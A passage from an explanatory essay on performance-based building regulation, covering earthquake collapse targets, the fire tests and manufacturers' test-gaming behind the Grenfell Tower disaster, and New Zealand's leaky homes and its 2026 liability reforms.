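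The record is weakest for earthquakes. An index of 1.75 means a notional chance of about 1 in 25 that a single beam will reach its limit within 50 years, not that a whole building will fall down. The National Bureau of Standards team accepted the low index partly because buildings didn't seem to be having problems, and partly because the simple calculation might ignore helpful effects, such as weak members passing some of their load to stronger ones. The team left the profession to decide whether earthquake loads should be higher.

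But a lack of problems proves little when the event that would cause them is rare. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a city once in 500 years on average. There is about a 90% chance that none will occur in the next 50 years, and in that case even the badly designed buildings will survive those 50 years. When the earthquake does come, it will test all the buildings on the same day. The developer of an AI agent can at least repeat a task thousands of times, which a city can't do with an earthquake.

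Engineers learned about earthquakes largely from failures. In 1971 the San Fernando earthquake in California destroyed the psychiatric unit of a hospital. Investigations of that earthquake and of others in Nicaragua in 1972 and Japan in 1978, along with studies of hurricanes and snow, revealed deficiencies in the codes of the time. Older practice had seemed adequate in many places only because it had not yet been tested.

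American codes now set an explicit target for the risk of collapse in earthquakes. According to ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, the 2016 edition of ASCE 7 adjusted earthquake loads in most places so that a standard building has a 1% chance of collapsing in 50 years. If the extreme earthquake used for design occurs, a standard building may have a 10% chance of total or partial collapse. The 1% figure is about seven times the chance that the same series of standards now accepts of one beam failing under snow, even though a building's collapse is worse.

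Researchers use a published method to estimate how likely a class of buildings is to collapse, and they have applied it to modern buildings. Calculations are therefore still compared with existing practice, but with much less evidence. Engineers could check a floor beam calculation against a great many beams that had carried their loads for decades, whereas the results for an extreme earthquake mostly have to be checked against other calculations and the few cities where such an earthquake has already happened.

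## Grenfell Tower: tests that did not measure the required result

Grenfell Tower was a concrete block of flats in west London, built in the 1970s. Its structure could survive a fire, but a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 covered it in new cladding. In June 2017 a kitchen fire reached the cladding and spread over the building in a few hours. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) records that the outer walls broke the Building Regulations because they did not adequately resist the spread of fire. Yet the cladding panels had a certificate, and the official guidance seemed to allow them.

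Each panel was 4 mm thick, with 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns, between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets. These panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly. The combustible foam insulation behind them also contributed.

### What the law required and what each test measured

Functional requirement B4(1) applied to the whole wall. It had to resist the spread of fire adequately, given the building's height, use and position. From 2006, Approved Document B gave two ways to show this for a tall building:

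- **Part by part:** above 18 metres, the outer surface had to reach "Class 0" or a European class, and the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility".
- **As a whole:** the complete wall had to pass a large fire test, BS 8414, judged by criteria in a document called BR 135.

| Link in the chain | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement B4(1) | The spread of fire over the whole wall | Any number or test |
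| Approved Document B | Two accepted routes to compliance | Whether a wall that followed them met B4(1) |
| Class 0 | Heat from a small sample, and flame moving sideways along a surface | Fire climbing a tall wall, and a core that the surface protects during the test |
| BS 8414 | Temperatures and visible damage on a wall at least 8 metres high | Walls made of other components |
| BR 135 | Whether certain temperatures stayed below a limit for 15 minutes | Any limit on falling or burning debris |

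A product could reach Class 0 through two small-scale tests. One heats the front of a 225 mm square sample for 20 minutes and measures the temperature of the gases in a chimney above it. The other measures how far flame travels along a surface in ten minutes. Both tests were mainly meant for room linings. A former official told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he couldn't explain why the guidance used Class 0 for the outside of tall buildings.

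The first test was especially unsuitable for a metal sandwich panel. The aluminium could shield the polyethylene from the flame, letting the plastic melt and flow away without catching fire. The chimney then stayed cooler, and the panel got a good result because the flame had barely reached its most dangerous part.

BS 8414 reproduces the real danger much more closely. The laboratory builds two walls at right angles and lights a large stack of timber in an opening at the bottom, to imitate flames coming out of a window. The stack burns for 30 minutes, with a peak output of 3 megawatts. Under BR 135, timing starts when a sensor 2.5 metres above the opening has stayed at 200°C or more for 30 seconds. The wall fails if, within the next 15 minutes, any sensor 5 metres above the opening shows a rise of more than 600°C for 30 seconds.

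Two of the scientists who had worked on the test could not explain to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry exactly how they had chosen these limits, which seemed to have emerged from discussion without specific data or calculations. The American furnace curve of 1918 had a similar origin, but engineers used it mostly to compare walls, whereas the BR 135 limits determined whether a combustible wall could go on a tower.

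Following the guidance therefore didn't guarantee a lawful wall. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry says this directly about the Class 0 route, and older editions of Approved Document B had warned of it. A wall could also pass BR 135 and still breach B4(1). It could stay below 600°C while dropping burning debris, which the criteria left the designer to consider separately. B4(1) also depends on the height and use of the building, and a test rig has no residents and is much shorter than a tower.

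### What the government had learned by 2002

The first warning came in 1991, when fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block on Merseyside with Class 0 cladding. Nobody died. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated, but its staff seem to have thought that Class 0 meant non-combustible. In 1994 a BRE scientist, Raymond Connolly, tested ten full-scale cladding systems, eight of them with Class 0 sheets, and the flames often reached the top of the rig. He concluded that small-scale tests alone were an inadequate guide to the hazard.

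In 1999, a man died in a similar fire at Garnock Court, a Scottish block. A parliamentary committee then recommended that all cladding systems either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It believed the government should not wait for a fire with many deaths before acting. The government added the full-scale test to the guidance but kept Class 0 as an alternative, so a manufacturer whose product would fail the full-scale test could still use the small-scale ones.

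BRE ran a further series for the government in 2001 and 2002. It bought in eleven products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four of them reached Class 0 when tested. One of the four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, the same type that later went on Grenfell Tower. BRE also tested it as part of a full-scale wall:

| Time after ignition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 3 minutes | The outside of the wall exceeded the temperature limit |
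| 4 minutes 12 seconds | Flames reached the top of the rig |
| 5 minutes | Flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig |
| 5 minutes 45 seconds | Staff ended the test |

(The Grenfell Tower Inquiry gives some of these times as decimals, so the seconds are approximate.)

The same panel had achieved the highest national class for linings but failed the large test about as badly as a product can. BRE reported to the government in September 2002 that the panel had met Class 0 but was one of the worst performers in two other kinds of fire test. It added only that the use of Class 0 in the guidance might need further consideration. The government did not change the guidance or warn the industry, and the results were not published until after the Grenfell fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that officials had deliberately hidden a danger they understood, and thought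 they had shelved the results and then forgotten them.

In 2000 another laboratory compared the British and European classes for the government, with similar results. Of 35 products that met Class 0, 31 reached European class B or better, one reached only C, two D and one E. The government still treated Class 0 and class B as alternatives in the guidance, and apparently never checked whether builders were using the four worst products widely.

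### How manufacturers used the tests

Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels, had them tested in France in 2004. A fabricator can either rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. The cassettes did much worse in the tests. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, certified the panels in 2008. It learned of the 2004 cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the Inquiry. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes, and Arconic had sent the BBA certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support their use there.

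People at Arconic knew that its paperwork was unreliable. In 2006 its British sales representative emailed senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates for other products to see if that would satisfy them. Even after the fire, an Arconic manager commented on a draft of a new BBA certificate but did not correct its fire rating, which was far too high. The BBA issued the certificate with that error in August 2017.

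Kingspan, which supplied about 5% of the tower's insulation, made a phenolic foam called K15. K15 is combustible, so under the guidance it could go on a tall building only as part of a complete wall that had passed the large-scale fire test. In May 2005 Kingspan tested a wall with a non-combustible cement-based board in front of the foam. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, nobody would have installed such boards in practice, and Kingspan chose them to represent every kind of non-combustible panel. The wall appeared to pass, and Kingspan used the result to sell K15 for tall buildings in general.

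By about 2006 Kingspan was also selling a different version of K15, having changed the chemicals and the manufacturing process and put small holes in the foil facing. The 2005 result therefore did not apply to the new version of the foam or to most of the walls that contained K15. An internal report to managers in 2008 described BRE as "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

Kingspan argues that the aluminium panels were unsafe with any insulation, and that it knows of no system using them that has passed BS 8414. That is a fair point about what caused the disaster at Grenfell, but it doesn't excuse selling K15 based on a test of one unusual wall.

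Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, wanted to compete with Kingspan but had no product for tall buildings. It calculated that this had lost it sales of 70,000 square metres in about six months. It gave the project to Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate with no scientific qualifications. In October 2013 he listed three walls that Celotex could test. One had a common aluminium panel and better fire barriers, another had a less combustible panel, and the third, his last resort, used cement board as Kingspan had. The next day he wrote that a standard aluminium panel "will melt and allow fire into the cavity".

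Celotex's insulation passed its fire test in May 2014. Inside Housing, citing expert evidence to the Inquiry, reported that the test wall had contained 6 mm magnesium oxide boards between the temperature recorders. The test report didn't describe the boards, and Celotex withdrew the test after the Grenfell fire. BR 135 depends on temperatures at a few known points, so a fire-resistant board in the right place can affect the result.

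Manufacturers can also improve their chances by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. If a poor design has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Celotex did much the same with its insulation's thermal performance, measuring it several times a day and declaring the best figure. A regulator who sees a single pass needs to know how many tests the manufacturer ran.

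### Who the testers worked for

BRE became a commercial organisation in 1997, and by the time of the fire it was the only British laboratory accredited to run BS 8414 tests. Manufacturers were its customers. Two former Kingspan employees said that BRE had advised on the wall for the 2005 test and suggested that a pass could support wider use of K15. A BRE scientist denied this, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found her evidence unconvincing and thought BRE had helped Kingspan much more than she admitted. But BRE eventually refused to write the wider approval that Kingspan wanted.

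BRE also worked for the government. From 1999 to 2008, Brian Martin split his time about equally between BRE and the department responsible for Approved Document B, and helped write both that guidance and BR 135. The second edition of BR 135, published in 2003, left out the first edition's warning that the small-scale tests gave information only about surfaces. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thinks commercial considerations probably contributed to the omission, though Martin denied that the aim was to avoid upsetting the industry.

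The BBA was slow to act even when it had identified a risk. Before the fire, it decided that certificates for panels like Arconic's should rule out use above 18 metres unless the manufacturer had better evidence. But it planned to add the restriction only when each certificate next came up for reissue, and it didn't publicise the change. Arconic's certificate had not yet been reissued when Grenfell Tower burned, so it did not include the restriction.

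A French insurer loses money if its inspector approves a bad building. But a laboratory or certifier that depends on manufacturers' fees may lose more by rejecting a bad product than by approving it, especially if it thinks a fire is unlikely and that someone else would be blamed.

### Did the performance approach cause the disaster?

One view is that this is what happens when a law requires a result that nobody can measure. Everyone had to rely on predictions from tests. Architects, builders and officials could all point to a recognised rating, and few asked what it measured. The phrase "legitimate self-delusion", from the 2002 Harvard workshop on performance-based regulation, describes the danger of trusting predicted performance. Coglianese's 2017 essay makes the related point that a firm can pass a test without achieving the rule's aim.

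The 1985 reform may also have kept bad tests in use longer. Before then, a manufacturer with an unusual product had to pass the prescribed test or get the law changed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry observes that afterwards the manufacturer could look for another way to show compliance, which reduced the pressure to keep the tests up to date. Malhotra, the fire researcher who described the reform in 1986, thought its consequences might take two or three decades to appear, and the Grenfell Tower fire happened 31 years after he wrote.

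The other view blames official guidance that people treated as law, dishonest manufacturers, and a government that ignored its own evidence. The strongest support for this view is that B4(1), though vague, led to the right answer. The two officials most closely involved with the guidance told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that they had thought these panels would breach B4(1) on a tall building. One of them accepted that the guidance seemed to allow the panels, but could not explain why. The failure was in the guidance's specific instructions, which were supposed to save people from having to interpret B4(1).

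The law encouraged builders to rely on the official guidance. Under the Building Act 1984, following an Approved Document counts as evidence in the builder's favour if somebody alleges a breach, though the evidence isn't conclusive. A cautious builder therefore had more reason to follow the guidance exactly than to ask whether the wall was safe. The Inquiry says the documents became a "de facto prescriptive code".

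Class 0 is also older than the 1985 reform. It first appeared in the 1965 regulations, which didn't apply to inner London. They required cladding with a combustible core to have a non-combustible layer at least an eighth of an inch (about 3.2 mm) thick on any exposed face. Grenfell's panels had 0.5 mm of aluminium and would have failed. In 1972 the government replaced the thickness rule with one of the small-scale tests. So replacing the thickness rule with a test did help such panels qualify, but this happened 13 years before the regulations became purely functional.

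The second view explains more of what happened. A poor test would have been just as dangerous in a prescriptive code, and dishonest manufacturers would have had the same reason to exploit it. The wall in the large test failed within minutes, which shows that engineers could check this result in advance well enough to reject the panels, but the guidance didn't require that test.

But defenders of performance standards can't treat the guidance as a separate problem, because a requirement as general as B4(1) needs guidance or approved tests before an ordinary builder can use it. If the guidance accepts two tests, the makers of bad products will choose the easier one. A performance code is therefore only as safe as the weakest evidence it accepts, so somebody has to keep checking that evidence for weaknesses after the code comes into force.

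### What England has changed

England kept its functional requirements after the fire and added other kinds of rule around them:

| Measure | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on combustible walls | Excludes most combustible materials from the outer walls of residential buildings over 18 metres, and polyethylene-core metal panels from buildings of any height | Prescriptive |
| Revised Approved Document B | Adds recipes, such as a second staircase in new blocks of flats over 18 metres from September 2026 | Prescriptive guidance for meeting a performance standard |
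| Approval stages under the Building Safety Act 2022 | Make developers of tall residential buildings get approval before they start work and again before people move in | Official checks, mostly against performance standards |
| Safety cases under the same Act | Make those responsible for an occupied tall block assess its fire and structural risks, control them and explain how in a report | Management-based |
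| Changes to building control | Give tall residential buildings to a public regulator, while developers of other buildings can still choose a council or a registered private firm | Decides who checks |
| Planned single construction regulator | Would bring together oversight of buildings, products and parts of the industry | Decides who checks |

The ban is the clearest return to prescription, although it still depends on tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry gives the limit for tall buildings as European class A2-s1,d0, and the tests for that class are harder for a sandwich panel to pass. One test that can support an A2 rating involves grinding a material to powder and burning it in oxygen, so a metal skin can't protect a plastic core. The ban also makes some safe walls with combustible parts illegal. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, given how badly people had judged which walls were safe.

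Safety cases address a different weakness, which is that a certificate describes a product on the day of the test, but a block of flats changes as residents replace doors and contractors drill through walls. Somebody now has a continuing duty to look for problems caused by such changes. The value of the safety case report depends on whether the regulator can recognise a bad one.

The approval stages restore an official check before the building is occupied. They also take time, because the regulator must judge each design separately. After long delays, the Building Safety Regulator ruled on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the government launched an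 independent review of whether the post-Grenfell system protects residents and supports safe building.

Reform has moved faster than repairs or punishment. In November 2026, MPs were still examining a bill to speed up work on dangerous cladding (Apps, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*, 2026). Police have sent prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 organisations, including the government department responsible for the guidance, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). More than nine years after the fire, the threat of liability has done little for the people who lived in the tower.

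The hardest remaining problem is who should test and certify products. The Inquiry wanted the single regulator to take over this work from commercial bodies. In its 2025 response, the government accepted a single regulator but refused to give it that role, because a regulator that certified products would have to police its own decisions. Manufacturers will therefore probably keep paying the organisations that judge their products, under closer supervision. Designing Buildings' *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser* (2026) reports that the government appointed an independent adviser in October 2026. The adviser may help ministers notice the next alarming test result, but the appointment doesn't change who pays for the test.

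## Who checks and who pays: New Zealand's leaky homes

In the 1990s New Zealand let people who were building a house choose whether the local council or a private certifier checked the work against a new performance-based code. Tens of thousands of houses from those years let in rain and rotted. Many of the builders had closed their firms by the time owners noticed, so councils, taxpayers and the owners paid most of the bill.

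### The 1991 Act

The reform followed long deliberation. According to the economist Brent Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, builders had complained about heavy-handed rules since at least the late 1970s, and official reviews took up much of the 1980s. Parliament then passed the Building Act 1991, and the new code came into force on 1 January 1993. The government hoped that builders would innovate more and that cheaper, better building would help the whole economy.

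A builder could follow an *acceptable solution*, New Zealand's name for a deemed-to-satisfy provision, or propose an alternative solution. The council had to decide whether it had reasonable grounds to think the alternative met the code, and some of the code's requirements were very general. Councils could take expert advice and could send doubtful or disputed cases to the Building Industry Authority (BIA), the national regulator. In *Best Practice Regulation*, the Treasury adviser Peter Mumford (2011) considers this an unusually pure version of the performance approach, because other countries kept more prescription in their systems.

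The Act also ended the councils' monopoly on inspection. Private certifiers approved by the BIA could check plans and building work instead, and Parliament expected the competition to improve the service. It may well have done so for builders who wanted quick approval. But the family that later bought the house had no say in who inspected it, and a certifier who insisted on rebuilding a badly sealed joint risked losing the next job to a less strict rival. Private inspectors in England face the same risk.

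### How the houses rotted

From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular, especially in the big cities. Land there was expensive, and the style fitted a larger house on a small plot. These houses lacked several things that had kept older ones dry:

| Defence | What it did | What builders did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Eaves | Kept much of the rain off the walls | Left them out |
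| Overlapping boards, and metal strips called *flashings* at the joints | Directed water back outside | Used *face-sealed* cladding, a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene that stays dry inside only while every joint is sealed |
| Gaps behind the cladding | Let water drain out and the timber dry | Often fixed the cladding with no drainage cavity |
| Treated timber framing | Resisted rot when damp | Often used untreated pine from 1995 |

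New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and much of its heavy rain comes with strong wind. The wind drove water through cracks and poorly sealed joints, such as those where a balcony met the wall. The walls had no cavity, so the water stayed inside and soaked into the frame. Untreated timber then rotted behind walls that could still look sound from the street.

Nobody decided to remove all these defences at once. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, explain that the Mediterranean style and the untreated timber came from separate decisions, at different times and for different reasons. An invented example shows why each change could look harmless. Suppose each of the four defences prevents rot in nine soakings out of ten, independently of the others. With all four, one soaking in 10,000 starts rot. Without the eaves, one in 1,000 does, which may still be too rare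 for anybody to notice. With only one defence left, one in ten does.

The untreated timber also complicates the case against performance standards. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, traces it to a 1995 change in the national standard for timber treatment. So at least one of the mistakes came from a standard written by a committee, not from a council misjudging an unusual design.

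In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimated for the government how many dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 had failed. Their central estimate, which Layton reports, was 42,000, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. They put repairs, legal and other costs at $11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about $269,000 per dwelling. (All amounts in this section are in New Zealand dollars.) Mosley cites other building experts who put the total at $23 billion for 89,000 dwellings.

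Some of the damage took decades to find. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, Auckland, built in about 2000 and checked by private inspectors for the council. In 2024 investigators found badly detailed flashings, no cavity, and timber so decayed that residents had to be kept away from parts of the structure. The price of a unit had peaked at $850,000, and the next sale was at about $420,000. Mosley applies that fall to every unit to estimate a total loss of $26.2 million. One sale is weak evidence of what the other 60 units are worth. But the fall is larger than the $200,000 to $300,000 per unit that he expects repairs to cost, and buyers may have been allowing for rot that nobody had found yet.

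### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The BIA appointed a group to investigate in February 2002. Its findings, usually called the Hunn report, blamed a "seeming lack of accountability" throughout the industry. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and each firm could pass responsibility down to the next. The workers fitting the cladding, flashings and pipes had to work in the right order, but often didn't because of pressure to save time and money. Responsibility was still unclear in 2009, when a government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while many builders thought it was the council's.

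Training was also poor. The government had dropped its apprenticeship scheme for builders, and the Hunn report found no suitable courses for inspectors. Councils made serious mistakes in the houses they checked themselves. They approved plans that lacked detail on how to keep water out, and sometimes issued certificates before finishing their inspections, so competition from private certifiers can't be the whole explanation.

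In his thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, Mumford puts more weight on how people learned. He argues that the 1991 reform allowed much larger jumps in technology while displacing the institutions that had pooled the lessons of trial and error. No new institutions replaced them. The system now relied on experts' judgement, but Mumford cites research suggesting that expertise usually takes at least ten years to develop, and nobody could have had that much experience of a new kind of wall in New Zealand's climate.

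Slow feedback made this worse, because a wall could take years to rot. A builder who came back to a damp patch would probably replace one faulty part without suspecting the whole design. Zuccollo and Hensen report that most people in the industry were also reluctant to accept the early evidence, even though similar designs had failed abroad. North Shore City Council later claimed in court that the BIA had known of emerging problems from 1998, four years before it set up its investigation. Builders kept building the same kind of house in the meantime.

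Zuccollo and Hensen also distinguish risk, where people know roughly how likely a failure is, from uncertainty, where they don't. Engineers know roughly how likely a steel beam is to fail under an ordinary floor load, but nobody knew this for face-sealed cladding over untreated pine. Builders, councils and buyers still acted as if the new houses were about as likely to fail as the old ones. Buyers generally believed that council approval meant the house was weathertight, so they had little reason to pay for a warranty or an independent opinion.

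Peter May, a political scientist whose 2003 article Layton quotes, thought that the leaks would have happened under the old rules too, but that somebody would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. He pointed to British Columbia and the United States, where new materials caused damp problems under quite different systems. Those examples are much better evidence that the leaks would have happened anyway than that somebody would have dealt with them in time. It seems plausible that a committee revising one standard for everyone would have noticed a pattern sooner than dozens of councils judging designs separately, but the 1995 timber standard shows that committees miss things too.

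Mumford proposes treating new technologies openly as experiments. Zuccollo and Hensen give the example of a regulator that allows 1,000 houses of a new design and inspects them regularly before deciding whether to allow more. If all 1,000 had failed at the average cost, the bill would have been about $270 million instead of $11.3 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen doubt that this would work for houses, because builders would have to wait too long for the results. That is a serious objection if the aim is to learn quickly, but the cap on numbers would still limit the damage, although 42 such trials at once would allow as many bad houses as PwC counted.

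### Did the reform still pay for itself?

Layton calls the leaky homes a regulatory failure but doubts that the reform's net cost was anything like $11.3 billion. PwC had estimated the repair bill. To judge the 1991 Act, one has to ask how much worse off the country was than it would have been under the old rules, and express every amount in the values of the year when Parliament made the decision. His calculation goes like this:

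| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with PwC's estimate in 2008 prices | | $11.3 billion |
| Convert to 1991 prices, since residential building prices had risen by 102% | ÷ 2.02 | $5.6 billion |
| Spread the repairs evenly over 1993–2020 and discount them at 8% a year | × 0.338 | $1.9 billion |
| Remove failures that would have happened under the old rules | − 23% | $1.46 billion |
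| Remove sales tax, which only moves money from owners to the government | ÷ 1.125 | $1.30 billion |
| Add 10% for leaking buildings that weren't dwellings | × 1.1 | $1.43 billion |

Discounting accounts for much of the result. At 8%, the rate that the New Zealand Treasury recommended, $100 spent in 2020 counts as only $9.94 in 1991. The 23% comes from May's opinion. Layton's own guess is that the old system would have needed three years to recognise the problem, so he takes three years' worth of failures out of the thirteen from 1993 to 2005.

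He then turns to the benefits. Builders completed $77.44 billion of buildings in those thirteen years, in 1991 prices. If greater freedom made building more productive by an average of about 1.8%, the gain would match the $1.43 billion cost. Layton thinks that is a modest amount to ask for. (Zuccollo and Hensen report it as 1.8% a year, which would be far more demanding, but Layton means an average over the whole period.)

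Layton's comparison is mistaken, however, because he discounts the cost of repairs to 1991 but not the $77.44 billion of building work. If that work was spread evenly over the thirteen years, discounting it in the same way reduces it to about $40 billion. The reform would then have needed an average gain of about 3.5% to break even, nearly twice his figure.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. Each row below the second changes one thing and otherwise discounts both sides at 8%:

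| Assumption | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Layton's figure, with only the repairs discounted | 1.8% |
| Repairs and building work both discounted | 3.5% |
| 22,000 failed dwellings at the same average cost | 1.9% |
| 89,000 failed dwellings costing $23 billion | 7.2% |
| The old rules would have prevented every failure | 4.6% |
| No discounting of either side | 5.4% |

Discounting makes the reform look better because any savings in construction came years before the repairs. None of these figures includes the cost of illness from mould, or of the stress on families, which Layton mentions but doesn't try to value.

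Layton's main point still holds after the correction, since even $1.43 billion with a few generous assumptions removed is far less than $11.3 billion. But he shows only how large the gain had to be, and nobody seems to have measured whether it was 1%, 4% or nothing. The leaky houses probably contributed little, because builders told the Hunn group that proper drainage and flashings would have added very little to the price. Most of the gain would have to come from other buildings, or from replacing many local codes with one national code.

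Even if the reform had a net benefit, the gains would have been spread across everyone who built or bought a building, while the losses fell on the minority of owners whose houses rotted. Many of those owners had most of their wealth in their house.

### Who paid for the repairs

New Zealand law made the builder, the designer and the council *jointly and severally liable* if each had been at fault, so an owner could recover the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose repairs cost $300,000, and a court finds the builder 80% at fault and the council 20%. If the builder's company no longer exists, the council pays all $300,000. Builders traded through small limited companies, and many had disappeared within ten years. This was Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay, but here another party at fault could pay. Councils could raise money through local property taxes, so they were often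 the last party left for owners to sue. In March 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed a duty of care to owners whether or not they lived in the building.

North Shore City Council tried to pass some of the cost to the BIA. In 1995 the BIA had reviewed the council's inspections and given them what vLex's *The BIA and leaky buildings* calls a "clean bill of health". In 2003, after the crisis emerged, the BIA strongly criticised the same practices. The council argued that if it had heard those criticisms in 1995, it would have improved its inspections and caught many of the defects. All the Supreme Court judges accepted that a poor review could, at least arguably, foreseeably lead to losses. But the majority held, over Chief Justice Elias's dissent, that the BIA's relationship with the council and the homeowners was too distant to create a duty of care.

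The BIA, which supervised the system, was therefore the one party at little risk of having to pay when a check failed. A council that missed a defect could owe far more than its share, while the BIA owed nothing for having approved that council's methods. This is defensible, because a regulator that could be sued over every council's inspections might spend its time protecting itself. But it also meant that the BIA had no fear of lawsuits to make it revisit its 1995 review.

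Taxpayers still paid for part of the repairs through a government scheme. The Crown and a participating council each contributed 25% of approved repair costs, and the owner paid the other half, sometimes with a government-guaranteed loan. The owner's half of an average repair was about $135,000. Owners who joined had to give up their claims against the Crown and that council. They could still sue builders, designers and private certifiers, but this helped only if the defendant had money to pay.

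Others got nothing because New Zealand law bars claims more than ten years after the faulty work. This rules out a claim for the Mount Albert townhouses. Mosley argues that the limit encourages the industry to make cladding that lasts only ten years, and wants a tribunal that could set the limit aside when a whole system has failed. That would help owners, but it would leave every council and builder with liabilities that insurers could not easily estimate.

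Layton, like Zuccollo and Hensen, worries that such rescues lead people to take more risks, because they expect the government to pay if enough of them lose money at once. Zuccollo and Hensen would prefer an insurance scheme that collects premiums beforehand. New Zealand had a similar scheme, the Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, which operated until 1987. In January 1990 the commission that designed the new building system recommended a body like it to manage the risks of performance-based rules, but Parliament adopted the rules without one.

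### Tighter checks after 2004

The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based system but made it more cautious and somewhat more prescriptive. Every council that approves building work now needs accreditation, and assessors examine its staff, equipment and procedures. Private bodies may also apply, but the Act first requires strong protection for consumers, and none had registered when Layton wrote in about 2011. In practice, councils had regained their monopoly on inspection, which New Zealand had earlier opened to competition.

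Stricter checks by many small authorities brought other problems. Layton counted 69 councils handling about 70,000 approvals a year, or roughly 1,000 each on average. Small councils outside the cities handled many fewer, so they had little chance to become expert in unusual designs. The 2009 review concluded that the system cost more than it needed to.

Layton also questions whether public inspectors should check for leaks. New Zealand inspects cars' brakes and emissions because they could harm other people, but leaves buyers to find out whether a car's roof leaks. A leaking house also harms mostly its owner. But a buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect a used car, whereas a house's flashings and timber are hidden behind the cladding before most buyers visit, so someone has to inspect them while the wall is open. That could be an insurer instead of a council, and legislation that the government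 introduced in June 2026 moves partly in that direction.

### The 2026 Bill

Under the Building Amendment Bill, each party at fault would pay only its own share of the loss. This is *proportionate liability*. According to the explanatory note in New Zealand Legislation's *Building Amendment Bill*, two kinds of compulsory cover would go with it:

- Home warranties for most residential work worth $100,000 or more, lasting at least one year for defects in general and ten years for structural ones.
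- Professional indemnity insurance for architects, engineers and others who contribute to a design.

In the example of the $300,000 repair, where the builder has gone and the council was 20% at fault, the change works like this:

| Rule | Council pays | Warranty provider pays | Owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 | – | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability, no warranty | $60,000 | – | $240,000 |
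| Proportionate liability, with a warranty that covers the defect | $60,000 | $240,000 | Nothing |

Chris Penk, the minister who introduced the Bill, said in the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) that councils had too long been left "footing the bill for defects they did not cause". That slightly overstates the case, since a council pays only if it was partly at fault. His successor, Simon Watts, made a better argument in the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026) to a builders' conference that September. He said that a party that may have to pay for everybody's mistakes makes decisions to limit its liability rather than to manage the risk, which adds cost and delay. Property Council New Zealand's *Building system reform* supports the change for similar reasons.

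The main argument against the new rule is in the Bill's own explanatory note, which accepts that owners will no longer be able to recover all their losses if a liable party is insolvent or missing. It describes the rule's focus as "the liability of the defendant and not the recovery of the plaintiff". Owners would therefore rely heavily on the warranties, which have gaps. A leak that hasn't damaged the structure might be covered for only a year. Engineering New Zealand's *Building Amendment Bill proposes major changes* reports that the requirement would apply only to buildings under 10 metres high, so buyers in taller blocks of flats would not get the same protection. A ten-year warranty would also have expired long before anyone found the rot in Mount Albert.

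Insurers may not want to offer this cover either. When Zuccollo and Hensen wrote in 2012, private insurers were reluctant to offer full home warranties because the cover lasts so long, the law kept changing and they knew too little about the risks. There are some signs of improvement. A ministry manager quoted in interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties* pointed to interest from possible new providers in Australia. But if cover became scarce or too expensive, the Bill would let the government suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time, and renew the suspension. Insurers are most likely to withdraw after a wave of defects. Proportionate liability would continue during a suspension, so owners could lose their warranties just when builders were going bankrupt.

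The effect on inspections is harder to predict. Suppose a more careful inspection cuts the chance of the $300,000 loss by two percentage points. That inspection is worth $6,000 to a council that expects to pay the whole loss, but only $1,200 to one that expects to pay a fifth. A council would have less reason to be thorough, and a warranty provider would have more, if it can afford to visit the site. But joint and several liability didn't make councils careful enough in the 1990s, because they didn't realise how much they would owe until years after the houses were built.

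The government is also letting the industry do more of the checking. Since 7 September 2026, approved plumbers and drainlayers have been able to apply to certify their own work without a council inspection. The Bill would let councils transfer their building control functions to private bodies. Watts added that a re-elected National Party would make councils accept certain experts' statements as proof of compliance. Unlike in the 1990s, someone other than the council would have a financial interest in the quality of houses and designs, because insurance would be compulsory. This arrangement resembles the French system, but it would protect owners less if the insurers left.

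The Bill would also abolish the separate levy that funds building research and let the ministry for building award the money, which could affect how soon anyone notices defective walls in future. BRANZ, the research body that has relied on the levy, objects in *The Building Amendment Bill introduced* (2026) that this would weaken independent research. BRANZ has an obvious interest in keeping its funding, but the Hunn report found that New Zealand had needed more independent research on leaks.

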